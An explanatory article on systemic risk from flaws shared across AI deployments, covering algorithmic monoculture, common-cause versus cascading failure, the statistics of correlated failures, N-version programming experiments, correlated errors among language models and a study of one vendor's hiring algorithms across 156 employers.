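# Systemic risk from flaws shared by many AI deployments

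## How a shared flaw differs from many separate ones

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, such as a market or a public service, breaks down or suffers serious harm, rather than just some of its parts. Economists developed the idea for banking, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers and lawmakers have since applied it to artificial intelligence, because many AI products that look separate share parts. A hospital's note-taking tool, a bank's chatbot and a school's tutoring app may all use the same language model. If that model has a flaw (a property that makes it behave wrongly under some conditions, whether or not it has yet done harm), all three products have it. Each of the three is a deployment, meaning one installation or use of an AI system by one organisation, product, vehicle or user group.

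A flaw shared by a thousand deployments is not necessarily a systemic risk. A car maker that fits the same faulty window switch to a million cars faces an expensive recall, but the roads stay open. It is hard to say what else makes a shared flaw a systemic risk, and what evidence would show that it is one.

### How one flaw reaches many deployments

The most obvious way for AI deployments to share a flaw is to run on the same model. A state-of-the-art general-purpose model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Few firms can afford that, so most others build on the models of those that can. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a small number of similar models drive most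 AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions, those agents will have failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases in common. Reliance by many decision-makers on the same or very similar algorithms is usually called algorithmic monoculture.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state the worry more fully in the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A small number of models, most of them from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields that together affect billions of people. A fault in one model "can propagate across all applications that depend on it", so a single vulnerability could do harm in several sectors at once. They discuss this under the heading of single points of failure, a term for components whose failure stops everything that depends on them. The term fits a model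 that goes offline better than one that keeps running and gives bad answers, because in the second case nothing stops and users may take a long time to notice.

Two developers can also end up with the same flaw without sharing a model. They may train on overlapping text, copy each other's published methods, or reward their models for the same kinds of answer. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways, though how often such models fail together would need to be measured. Flaws shared in this way are the most awkward for a buyer, because there is no common component to name in a contract or replace.

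A vendor's software can also spread flaws among its customers. Two customers may have models fitted to their own data but still run the same code around them, with the same default settings and update channel. A single update can then put a new flaw into every customer's system within hours.

Finally, many AI products run on computers and network connections rented from the same hosting companies. *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (Business Quarter, 2026) points out that using several AI suppliers gives a firm some protection if one fails, but a single outage can still disable several if they run on the same infrastructure. This can happen even when the AI itself is working properly.

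One product can be exposed through all these routes at once, and nobody has a full list of the dependencies. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers, regulators and policymakers struggle to keep track of the many applications one model supports, which also makes thorough testing before release very hard.

The structural argument so far shows that a flaw could spread widely, but it gives little indication of how often this happens or how much harm follows. The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged in 2025 that there was "little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure".

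### Common-cause and cascading failure

Engineers distinguish two ways that many units can fail. In a common-cause failure, several units fail from the same cause, and no unit's failure causes another's. In a cascading failure, one unit's failure causes others, which may cause still more.

In 2024, a faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices around the world. The incident had no direct connection with AI, but it shows how a common cause can produce many failures. Each device crashed because it had installed the same bad update, and it would have crashed even if every other device had kept working.

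The bank runs of the 1930s are the standard example of a cascade. A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, so it cannot repay them all at once. When one bank failed, depositors elsewhere panicked and withdrew their savings, and banks that might have survived a calm year ran out of cash. A bank could fail this way without having made the same bad loans as the first. Banking was also tightly coupled, meaning that there was little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading between banks. Depositors can withdraw all of a bank's cash in a day, but the bank needs months to sell its loans.

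In a cascade, preventing the first unit's failure would also save the others, but units with a common cause of failure would fail anyway. The remedies differ, and a regulator who mistakes one kind of failure for the other will spend money on the wrong one. Barriers between units can stop a cascade, but they don't help when a thousand machines already contain the same defect. Preventing those failures requires repairing the defect or having used different machines from the start.

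Writers on banking drew the same distinction decades ago. *Does Bank Regulation Retard or Contribute to Systemic Risk?*, a Stanford paper, lists three ways a banking system might collapse. First, a large outside shock can hit many banks together, which is the common-cause pattern. Second, one or a few major banks can fail and set off a chain reaction among the institutions connected to them. Third, depositors who see one bank fail may conclude that similar banks are in trouble. Similarly, when a flaw in an AI model comes to light at one company, others that use the same model may switch off their own systems, causing disruption even where the flaw had done them no harm. Such an event involves both a shared flaw and a chain reaction, which is one reason real incidents seldom fit a single label.

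### The arithmetic of a shared fault

If 1,000 deployments each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a year. This is true whether or not the failures are linked, because expected values add the same way in both cases.

The spread around the average of 10 depends on whether deployments share flaws. If each deployment has its own separate faults, so that failures are independent, the variance of the yearly count is np(1 − p), where n is the number of deployments and p is the chance that each one fails in a year. Here the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3. Most years have between 7 and 13 failures, and roughly one year in 670 has more than 20.

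If all 1,000 deployments instead share one fault, they all fail together in one year out of 100, and none fail in the other 99. The average is still 10 failures a year, but the variance rises to n²p(1 − p), or 9,900, and the standard deviation is about 100.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If ρ stands for the correlation between the failures of any two deployments, the variance is np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ], which gives:

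| Correlation between any two deployments | Expected failures a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 10 | 99.5 |

The correlation in the 0.01 row would be hard to notice in only two deployments, because it raises the chance that both fail in the same year from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. Across all 1,000 deployments, however, it more than triples the spread. The 1 in 10,000 figure is the independence baseline, the rate of joint failure expected if each deployment failed independently. Failures that occur together more often than this are correlated, whatever the reason.

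In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own name, prove a general version of this point for a fleet of AI agents built on one model. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. In the example above, if faults are separate, the worst 1% of years bring an average of about 19 failures, or 2% of the fleet. That share falls to about 1.3% in a fleet of 10,000, whereas a fully shared fault takes down the entire fleet at either size. Dividing the fleet into segments can limit contagion between agents, which Nagaraj and Lee treat as a distinct process, but the minimum loss from the shared fault falls only if somebody prevents the harmful action or reduces dependence on the shared model. They call their numbers illustrative and name calibration to real deployments as the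 central open problem, so the theorem does not establish how large the common exposure is in any actual market.

The worked example is also more extreme than most shared flaws because it assumes that the fault acts everywhere at once. Many flaws act only when something triggers them. Suppose all 1,000 deployments are known to contain the same defect, but it acts only when a user makes a rare kind of request, which each deployment receives in 1% of years, independently of the others. The standard deviation then drops back to 3. An engineer who traced the failures would find a single cause, even though the yearly counts would not look unusual. Failures can also coincide without a shared flaw. A storm may knock out different kinds of machines on the same afternoon, and Nagaraj and Lee show that agents that defer to one another more under stress acquire a common factor even without a shared shock.

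The arithmetic also counts failures rather than harm. If every failure does the same harm, ten a year for a century do as much in total as a thousand in one year. A shared flaw is worse on average only if simultaneous failures each do more harm than scattered ones, which they often do. A clinic whose booking system fails can send patients to another clinic nearby, unless that clinic uses the same system. Repair staff who can handle ten faults a year also cannot handle a thousand in a week.

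The difference matters to insurers even when the average loss is the same. An insurer with enough money to cover 20 failures runs short one year in 670 if the faults are separate, but if there is one shared fault, it faces 1,000 claims once in a century.

### What "systemic" means in finance, and in the study of AI

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, complained that systemic risk "is not clearly defined". Their own definition has become one of the most cited: the risk or probability of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns of individual parts. In 2008 the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz defined it more narrowly, as the probability that an event sets off "a series of successive losses along a chain" of institutions or markets, so that the losses accumulate.

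These definitions classify some cases differently. Kaufman and Scott's covers any breakdown of the system as a whole, however it happens. Schwarcz's requires a chain of failures in which each causes the next. The 8.5 million disabled devices would not meet it by themselves, because they failed simultaneously and none caused another to fail. It would apply only once the stoppages began to cause losses at other firms. The physicist and sociologist Dirk Helbing also defines systemic risk by interdependent, "cascading" failures in a network. Under these stricter definitions, a language model that makes the same mistake for a thousand unconnected users poses no systemic risk, however large the total damage. Most people who write about AI monoculture want a broader definition, and they should say so, because the evidence from bank panics that gives the term its force is largely about chains of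 failures.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, make the most deliberate attempt at a wider sense. They collected definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems and drew four criteria from them:

- scale: the harm affects large portions of a whole system;
- collective harm: the damage exceeds the sum of what individuals suffer, as when an institution stops doing its job;
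- irreversibility: the harm may be lasting or impossible to undo;
- complexity: the parts interact so closely that effects spread in ways nobody can fully predict.

Hacker and colleagues distinguish levels at which systemic risk can appear. It may come from one model that many organisations have adopted, or from several models that fail together because their developers used similar data or architectures. It may also arise when a company builds AI into a large online platform, or when a public or financial institution builds it into its decisions. The European Union's legal definition ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, and Hacker and colleagues consider it too narrow.

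They apply the criteria to hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence. A wrong birthday is a local error. They argue that even ChatGPT's false claim connecting a Norwegian man with the murder of children may not be systemic if such cases remain exceptional. They consider widespread falsehood different because it erodes public trust in sources of information, including evidence in court, and correcting individual statements does not restore that trust.

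Hacker and colleagues' reasoning is coherent, but the step from many errors to lost trust is a prediction, which they support more with argument than with measurement. They apply their framework to large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage. Because all three readily qualify as systemic, each criterion needs more precise evidence before the framework can distinguish a systemic flaw from a common one. The criteria also do not require a shared flaw, since the energy use of data centres can count as systemic harm even though it involves no defect.

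### Concentration and correlation

The distinction matters commercially to insurers, who stay solvent by covering many risks that do not all cause losses at once. On 23 November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a study of how AI losses might spread. In its announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), the university warned that seemingly independent systems can share underlying weaknesses, and that the resulting failures could affect entire industries.

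*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) presents the study's main contribution, a distinction between concentration risk and correlation risk. Concentration risk arises when organisations rely on common providers, models or infrastructure, so that one disruption affects many of them. Correlation risk arises when separate systems have similar data, architecture, decision logic or patterns of behaviour and therefore fail in similar ways, without a common provider or an outage. Business Quarter describes how such systems could keep running while making similar bad decisions at different companies. The first sign might be a pattern in complaints or lawsuits. A statistician would call the failures correlated in both situations, but Zurich uses the word only for the second, which is harder to see.

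The distinction between concentration and correlation is useful to buyers because adding a second supplier reduces concentration but may not reduce correlation. However, the study is weak evidence of danger. The researchers conducted 50 interviews between July and September 2026, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists, and they measured neither the frequency of systemic AI failures nor the financial losses. Their findings are informed opinion, mostly from inside one company with an interest in how people think about insurable risk.

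Zurich and St. Gallen also sort risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. Risks that have identifiable causes and can affect many companies at once are in a different zone from systemic risks, whose scale and causes can hardly be determined in advance. Even in an insurer's scheme, then, a common cause with many victims is not enough to make a risk systemic. Because the label depends partly on ignorance, a failure may move to another zone once investigators understand it.

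The study suggests that outsiders could watch the insurance market, where rising premiums, lower coverage limits, more exclusions and heavier documentation requirements could be early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. This one indicator showed no warning in August 2026, when a Reuters report cited by Cueto found that insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI and were not adding exclusions.

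### Four questions for each case

The definitions above overlap but differ, and several concern what might happen, which no incident can settle. The four questions below narrow them to points that evidence can address. These questions are a working synthesis, not an established standard, and the cases that follow will be used both to apply and to test them.

1. Shared cause: can investigators trace the failures to one cause?
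2. Coincidence: do the failures occur together more often than independence predicts?
3. Wider consequence: does the harm go beyond the sum of individual losses?
4. Recovery: can somebody withdraw the flaw everywhere, and are there substitutes in the meantime?

A flaw shared by many AI deployments is, on that basis alone, an ordinary product defect with many buyers. To call it systemic, the most important further condition is that it has wider consequences, since every definition from finance depends on harm to the system. The case is stronger if recovery is difficult, because a system that can return to normal the same day has not broken down the way banks did in the 1930s.

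Good evidence of a shared cause is specific, such as a version number, a line of code, or an error that engineers can reproduce in two deployments and remove from both with the same fix. Similar symptoms are weaker evidence. Two chatbots that give the same wrong date may run on the same model, or their developers may have trained them on the same inaccurate web page.

Judging whether failures coincide unusually often requires a baseline, and therefore a count of the deployments that did not fail, which news reports rarely include. The time window also matters. A thousand failures spread over a year and a thousand within one hour give the same annual total, but only the second can exhaust every repair team at once. Even a cluster of failures is not enough to establish systemic risk. Kaufman and Scott noted that bank failures often come in clusters and asked whether those clusters reflect systemic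 risk. A regional slump can ruin many badly run banks in one year while sound ones carry on.

The signs of wider consequence are a function that stopped, such as emergency calls, payments or hiring in some trade, and harm that adding up each user's own losses would miss. Cascades also count, since they spread damage to organisations without the flaw. Hacker and colleagues' criterion of complexity has no separate question because it concerns how far people could have predicted an outcome, which is very hard to judge fairly after the event.

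A shared flaw can be easier to repair than many separate ones. A company that hosts a model for all its customers may be able to fix every deployment at once with a rollback, which replaces the faulty version with an earlier one that worked, whereas separate faults each need their own repair. This advantage disappears when customers hold their own copies of the model, or when the flaw has already passed into things the system produced. Bengio and colleagues add that repairs after release disrupt operations and that current measures have limited effect. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no monitoring can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible, though this depends on their assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action in time.

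Companies may need a substitute system while a flaw is being repaired. Zurich advises them to test whether they can keep critical activities running, override AI decisions or switch to an alternative during a disruption. The alternative helps only if it doesn't have the same flaw, which a buyer cannot tell from the supplier's name. Finding out requires running both systems on the same tasks and comparing their mistakes.

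## Do separately built systems fail together? From 27 programs to 350 language models

Engineers began comparing the mistakes of separately written computer programs in the late 1970s, because aircraft, railways and nuclear plants rely on backups. Redundancy, fitting several units to do the same job, protects well against wear, since two valves seldom wear out on the same day. It does less against design errors, because a second copy of a program contains the same errors as the first. With design diversity, separate teams build the units in the hope that the teams will make different errors. In the best-known form, N-version programming, N teams each write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the programs on every input, and a voting routine outputs the majority answer.

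If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail on only one input in a million. By the mid-1980s Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways was using pairs of programs to control signals around Gothenburg. Nobody had run an experiment large enough to show whether such programs fail independently.

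### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program. It had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked alone from the same document and were told not to discuss it. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program.

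Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average was about 700 failures in the million. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, ten times the expected number and about 100 standard deviations above it. The gap was wider for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, while independent failures would have produced less than one such input. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

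Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, that pair would be expected to fail together about 0.3 times in the million inputs. Another California program failed on 260 inputs, but never on the same input as any Virginia program. Distance between the teams did not generally prevent shared faults, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved both universities.

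About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in mathematics but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. This fault made two programs fail on the same input only eight times. In another case, programmers tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this fault and another failed 37 times, and both programs failed on all 37 of those inputs.

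The specification probably did not cause the shared mistakes, since researchers had already corrected it during an earlier experiment. The students also largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest. They seem to have made the same mistakes because those mistakes are easy to make when solving that problem. A rollback cannot remove this kind of shared cause, because each program needs its own correction.

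### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson (1990) quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual development process, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the problem was too small to allow real diversity. In their own study of six programs, the critics had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair.

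Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any of the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates. Their better argument was that counting identical faults cannot show whether programs fail independently. Independence depends on which inputs make each program fail, and two quite different faults can cause failures on the same input. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program. The study of six programs had not reported the failure rates needed to test independence.

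A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This is strong support, because the programmers had used a method close to the one the critics recommended. The critics' complaint about realism has held up better, because all these experiments used students and small programs. We therefore can't use the tenfold excess to predict what professional teams would produce on a large system.

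Redundancy still improved reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when three of the 27 programs vote, the trio is on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. By the published counts, the average trio failed roughly 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, about one failure in a million would be expected for a trio. Littlewood and colleagues add that some trios were considerably worse than some single programs, so the average does not guarantee that a particular trio will be reliable.

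### Why separate work produces joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why programs can fail together even when their programmers never communicate. Of all the programs that people might write to a given specification, some share, t(x), will fail on input x. An easy input has a t(x) near zero, and a hard one might have a t(x) of 0.5.

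Now draw two programs at random, independently of each other. On a particular input x, the chance that both fail is t(x) × t(x). To find how often both fail in use, average this over all inputs:

E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

The first term on the right is the independence baseline, the average failure rate multiplied by itself. The second is the variance of t, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so the joint failure rate is, on average, at least as high as the baseline, and equals it only if every input is equally hard.

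Suppose that t = 0.5 for 1% of inputs and that no program fails on the rest. A randomly chosen program then fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of inputs, or one in 200. If failures were independent, two such programs would both fail on 0.005² = 0.000025 of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 of inputs, which is 100 times as many, because any input that makes one program fail must be one of the hard ones, and the other program fails on half of those.

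The error from assuming independence grows as designers add versions. In an example that Eckhardt and Lee constructed, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail. If programs failed independently, five versions with a majority vote would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but their model requires seventeen. On any input that more than half of programs would get wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

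These are averages over all the pairs that might have been drawn, so a particular pair can do better. Using different methods can also help. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) gives each team its own difficulty function, for instance because one team must use a different programming language. The covariance between the two functions then replaces the variance. If inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, the covariance is negative and the pair fails together less often than independence predicts. A project manager who wants that benefit has to vary the methods, since hiring different people to work the same way may not be enough.

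### The beta factor for safety equipment

Engineers who design sensors, valves and shutdown systems usually work with a simpler model. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, trace it to K. N. Fleming in 1975. It divides the failures of each channel, meaning one complete unit that can do the job alone, into two groups. A share β comes from causes that disable every channel at once, and the rest are independent. If each of two channels fails with probability p, both fail with probability of about

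[(1 − β)p]² + βp

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the independent part is 0.00095², or about 0.0000009, and the common-cause part is 0.00005. Joint failure is therefore about 51 times as likely as the one in a million that independence predicts. Nearly all of this risk comes from the 5% of failures with a common cause, so adding a third channel would hardly reduce it.

According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values of β from 0.5% to 5% for units that process signals and from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Their slides also mention complaints that the checklist's scores look arbitrary. The American nuclear industry has actual failure records. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that for one type of pump installed in pairs, about 1% of failure events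 disabled both. Common-cause events of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which leaves analysts with less data for their estimates.

The 27 student programs fall within the same range. Judging from their failure counts, a random pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, just under 2% of the average program's failures. That is still about 36 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently. But the beta factor assumes that a common cause disables every channel, and in this respect it describes the programs badly, because no more than eight of the 27 failed on any one input. It better describes two AI products that call the same hosted model and stop working when it does. For models built by different companies, the closer analogy is variation in how difficult the inputs are.

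### Language models that give the same wrong answer

N-version programming was too expensive for all but a few safety-critical industries. Language models have made code so cheap that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The reliability gained this way and the value of hiring one AI vendor to check another both depend on whether the models make different mistakes.

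Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Most of their evidence comes from two public leaderboards that record how models answer multiple-choice questions. One belongs to Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, and the other is Stanford University's HELM. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

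| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that agree more than chance | 97.5% | 100% |

The chance rates differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options each, while most of those on Hugging Face have nine.

Knight and Leveson used a different measure. They counted how often programs failed on the same input, whereas the 60% covers only cases where two models are both wrong and doesn't measure how common those cases are. In those cases, comparing the models' answers would reveal the problem only 40% of the time. The distinction also came up in the dispute over the 27 programs. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if its versions make similar errors, and Knight and Leveson answered that a system that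 can't reach a majority has also failed. A company that uses a second model to catch the first one's mistakes should care most about identical errors, but a company that needs a correct answer every time also has to worry about cases where the models make different errors.

Models with a common origin agreed more often when both were wrong. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. These effects are modest, given that a typical pair sharing neither still agreed on about 40% of joint errors. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points.

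When both models in a pair were more accurate, their errors were also more similar, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. The same pattern appeared in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. If the pattern continues, buyers who always choose the best available models will end up with models whose errors are increasingly similar. The study only covers models up to about the end of 2024, so newer ones need to be tested separately.

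On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost none on these questions.

### Could the test questions be at fault?

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake.

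A few wrong official answers can make accurate models look more alike than inaccurate ones, which is the pattern in the data. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, 20 of them have wrong official answers, and models' real errors coincide only by chance. Two strong models both make real errors on 60 questions and pick the same wrong option on 20 of those. They also both answer the 20 flawed questions correctly and are marked wrong, so their measured agreement is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Two weaker models both make real errors on 300 questions and pick the same wrong option on 100 of those. If they also answer the 20 flawed questions correctly, their measured agreement is 120 out of 320, or 37.5%.

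Bad official answers are unlikely to explain all of the agreement. If real errors coincided only by chance, bad official answers would have to account for about 40% of the average pair's joint errors on HELM and a third on Hugging Face, even if models agreed perfectly on the faulty questions. Ambiguous questions and tempting wrong options probably contribute too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are harder, and that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and may attract better models. Tempting wrong options are a fair test of shared error because real tasks also contain traps, such as the forgotten 180-degree angle, whereas wrong official answers only add measurement error. Repeating the analysis on questions that experts had rechecked would show how much each contributes.

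The résumé data also have this problem. Kim and colleagues defined a model's error on a résumé as its rating minus a human's rating, so if the human misjudged the résumé, all the models appear to err in the same direction.

### Forecasting errors in 2026

A newer study has a similar difficulty. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question is the forecast minus the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

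The correlation of 0.77 is less impressive than it looks, because every model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome. Suppose two people each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without reading the question or talking to each other, and half of the questions turn out yes. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each person's guesses have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. The three models were far more accurate than random guessers, but a correlation of 0.77 does not by itself show that they misjudged the same questions for the same reasons. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that ended in yes and in no would remove the effect of the shared outcome.

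All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. The study has other limits, several of which Spiro states. The models answered after the events, so they may have seen some outcomes in training, although the correlation was 0.78 without the 27% of questions where this seemed likely. All the main results come from one wording of the prompt, and the models are now old.

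Spiro also tested whether people on Metaculus had moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On 179 questions that were open before and after that date, the human forecasts did move in the models' direction, but the general movement towards the true outcome could explain this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it does little to rule one out. So far, there is evidence that the models make similar errors, but not that these errors have distorted the wider group's judgement.

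### What a second vendor achieves

In the experiments above, a second model is sometimes right when the first is wrong, but less often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. The experiments did not test outages, so they give no reason to doubt the value of a second vendor when the first is down.

Comparing two systems helps most when somebody can act safely on a disagreement. On the A310, when the two programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures, so nobody had to work out which program was right. In Gothenburg, the signals turned red when the programs disagreed. A bank could likewise send a loan application to a human when two models disagree about it. The comparison helps less when a product has to answer immediately with nobody to consult, and it gives no warning when both models give the same wrong answer.

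Shared errors also affect testing when one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It often overstated accuracy more for models from its own developer. A company that checks its chatbot this way could record a falling error rate while the errors that both models make remain.

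Diversity can also reduce accuracy. In a simulated hiring market, Kim and colleagues found that firms chose better candidates when they all used the latest models than when they picked models at random, even though the latest models' errors were more alike. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication guards against mistakes in the requirements.

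Testing two models on the same tasks is practical for common errors, but rare errors require many more tasks. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 4,600 tasks in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one task in 1,000, and about 46,000 for one in 10,000. For the much stricter targets of life-critical software, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that separately built programs fail independently.

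Developers may be able to make models differ on purpose. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how to train several accurate models from a single dataset so that they rarely all fail on the same case. Some errors come from random choices made during training, such as a model's starting values. Rerunning the training with new random choices helps with these errors, and under a stability condition the paper specifies, the chance that every model fails on a given case falls exponentially with the number of runs.

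Repeating the training does little when the data are at fault. Suppose one qualified loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and several banks train their models on the same 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the examples include nobody from that group, in which case every bank's model may reject its members, however many times the banks retrain. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls below 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, collecting more data is necessary. Their results are mathematical and concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, so we don't yet know how much such methods would help with language models.

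## One vendor's hiring algorithms at 156 employers

A job applicant who fails one employer's screening can try another, but the second attempt is less likely to succeed if both employers judge people the same way. Many large employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors, so some applicants may face systemic rejection, in which every employer they apply to turns them down. Researchers discussed this risk for years without data on real applicants, because vendors rarely share their records with outsiders.

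*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants for 156 employers in 11 industries. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication but could not veto their findings.

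### From a game to a recommendation

Pymetrics asks applicants to play 12 or 16 short online games. One measures willingness to take risks by having players pop balloons, as Sarah Bana describes to Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*. Others measure traits such as processing speed, trust and planning ability. The software turns each person's play into a long list of numbers, called features. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. Pymetrics stores the features and reuses them if the person applies to another of its clients within 330 days.

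Pymetrics then trains a model for the position. The employer picks at least 50 people who already do the job, and the model learns to distinguish their features from those of random people in the pymetrics database. It scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. A high score therefore means that an applicant plays the games like the current staff, but they may or may not do the job well. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well the models pick good workers.

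On average, 41.8% of applications ended without a recommendation. The researchers count these as rejections because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications and hiring managers could not have read them all. The assumption is reasonable, but the records do not show who got an interview or a job.

Forty-two models served more than one company, so 142 pairs of employers shared a model. Anyone who applied to both employers in such a pair would get the same score from each. Few people did, so shared models explain little of what follows. In most cases the employers had different models that the vendor had built by the same method from the same games.

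### Rejection from every position

About 84% of the applicants applied to only one position at a pymetrics client. Of the 35,712 who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4%, or only about 20 people, received none.

Some applicants would be rejected everywhere even if employers' decisions were unrelated, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated an independence baseline. For each applicant, they multiplied the rejection rates of the positions that person had applied to. Someone who applied to four positions that reject 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of applicants would have a 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3.6% chance of being rejected from all four. This is also the chance that four different people, each applying to one of the positions, would all be rejected. The baseline is the average of these chances over everyone with the same number of applications.

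If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications and under 0.02% for ten. The researchers' baseline instead uses each position's actual rejection rate, which accounts for people who apply to selective jobs. The observed rate exceeded the baseline for every number of applications they examined, by far more than chance could explain.

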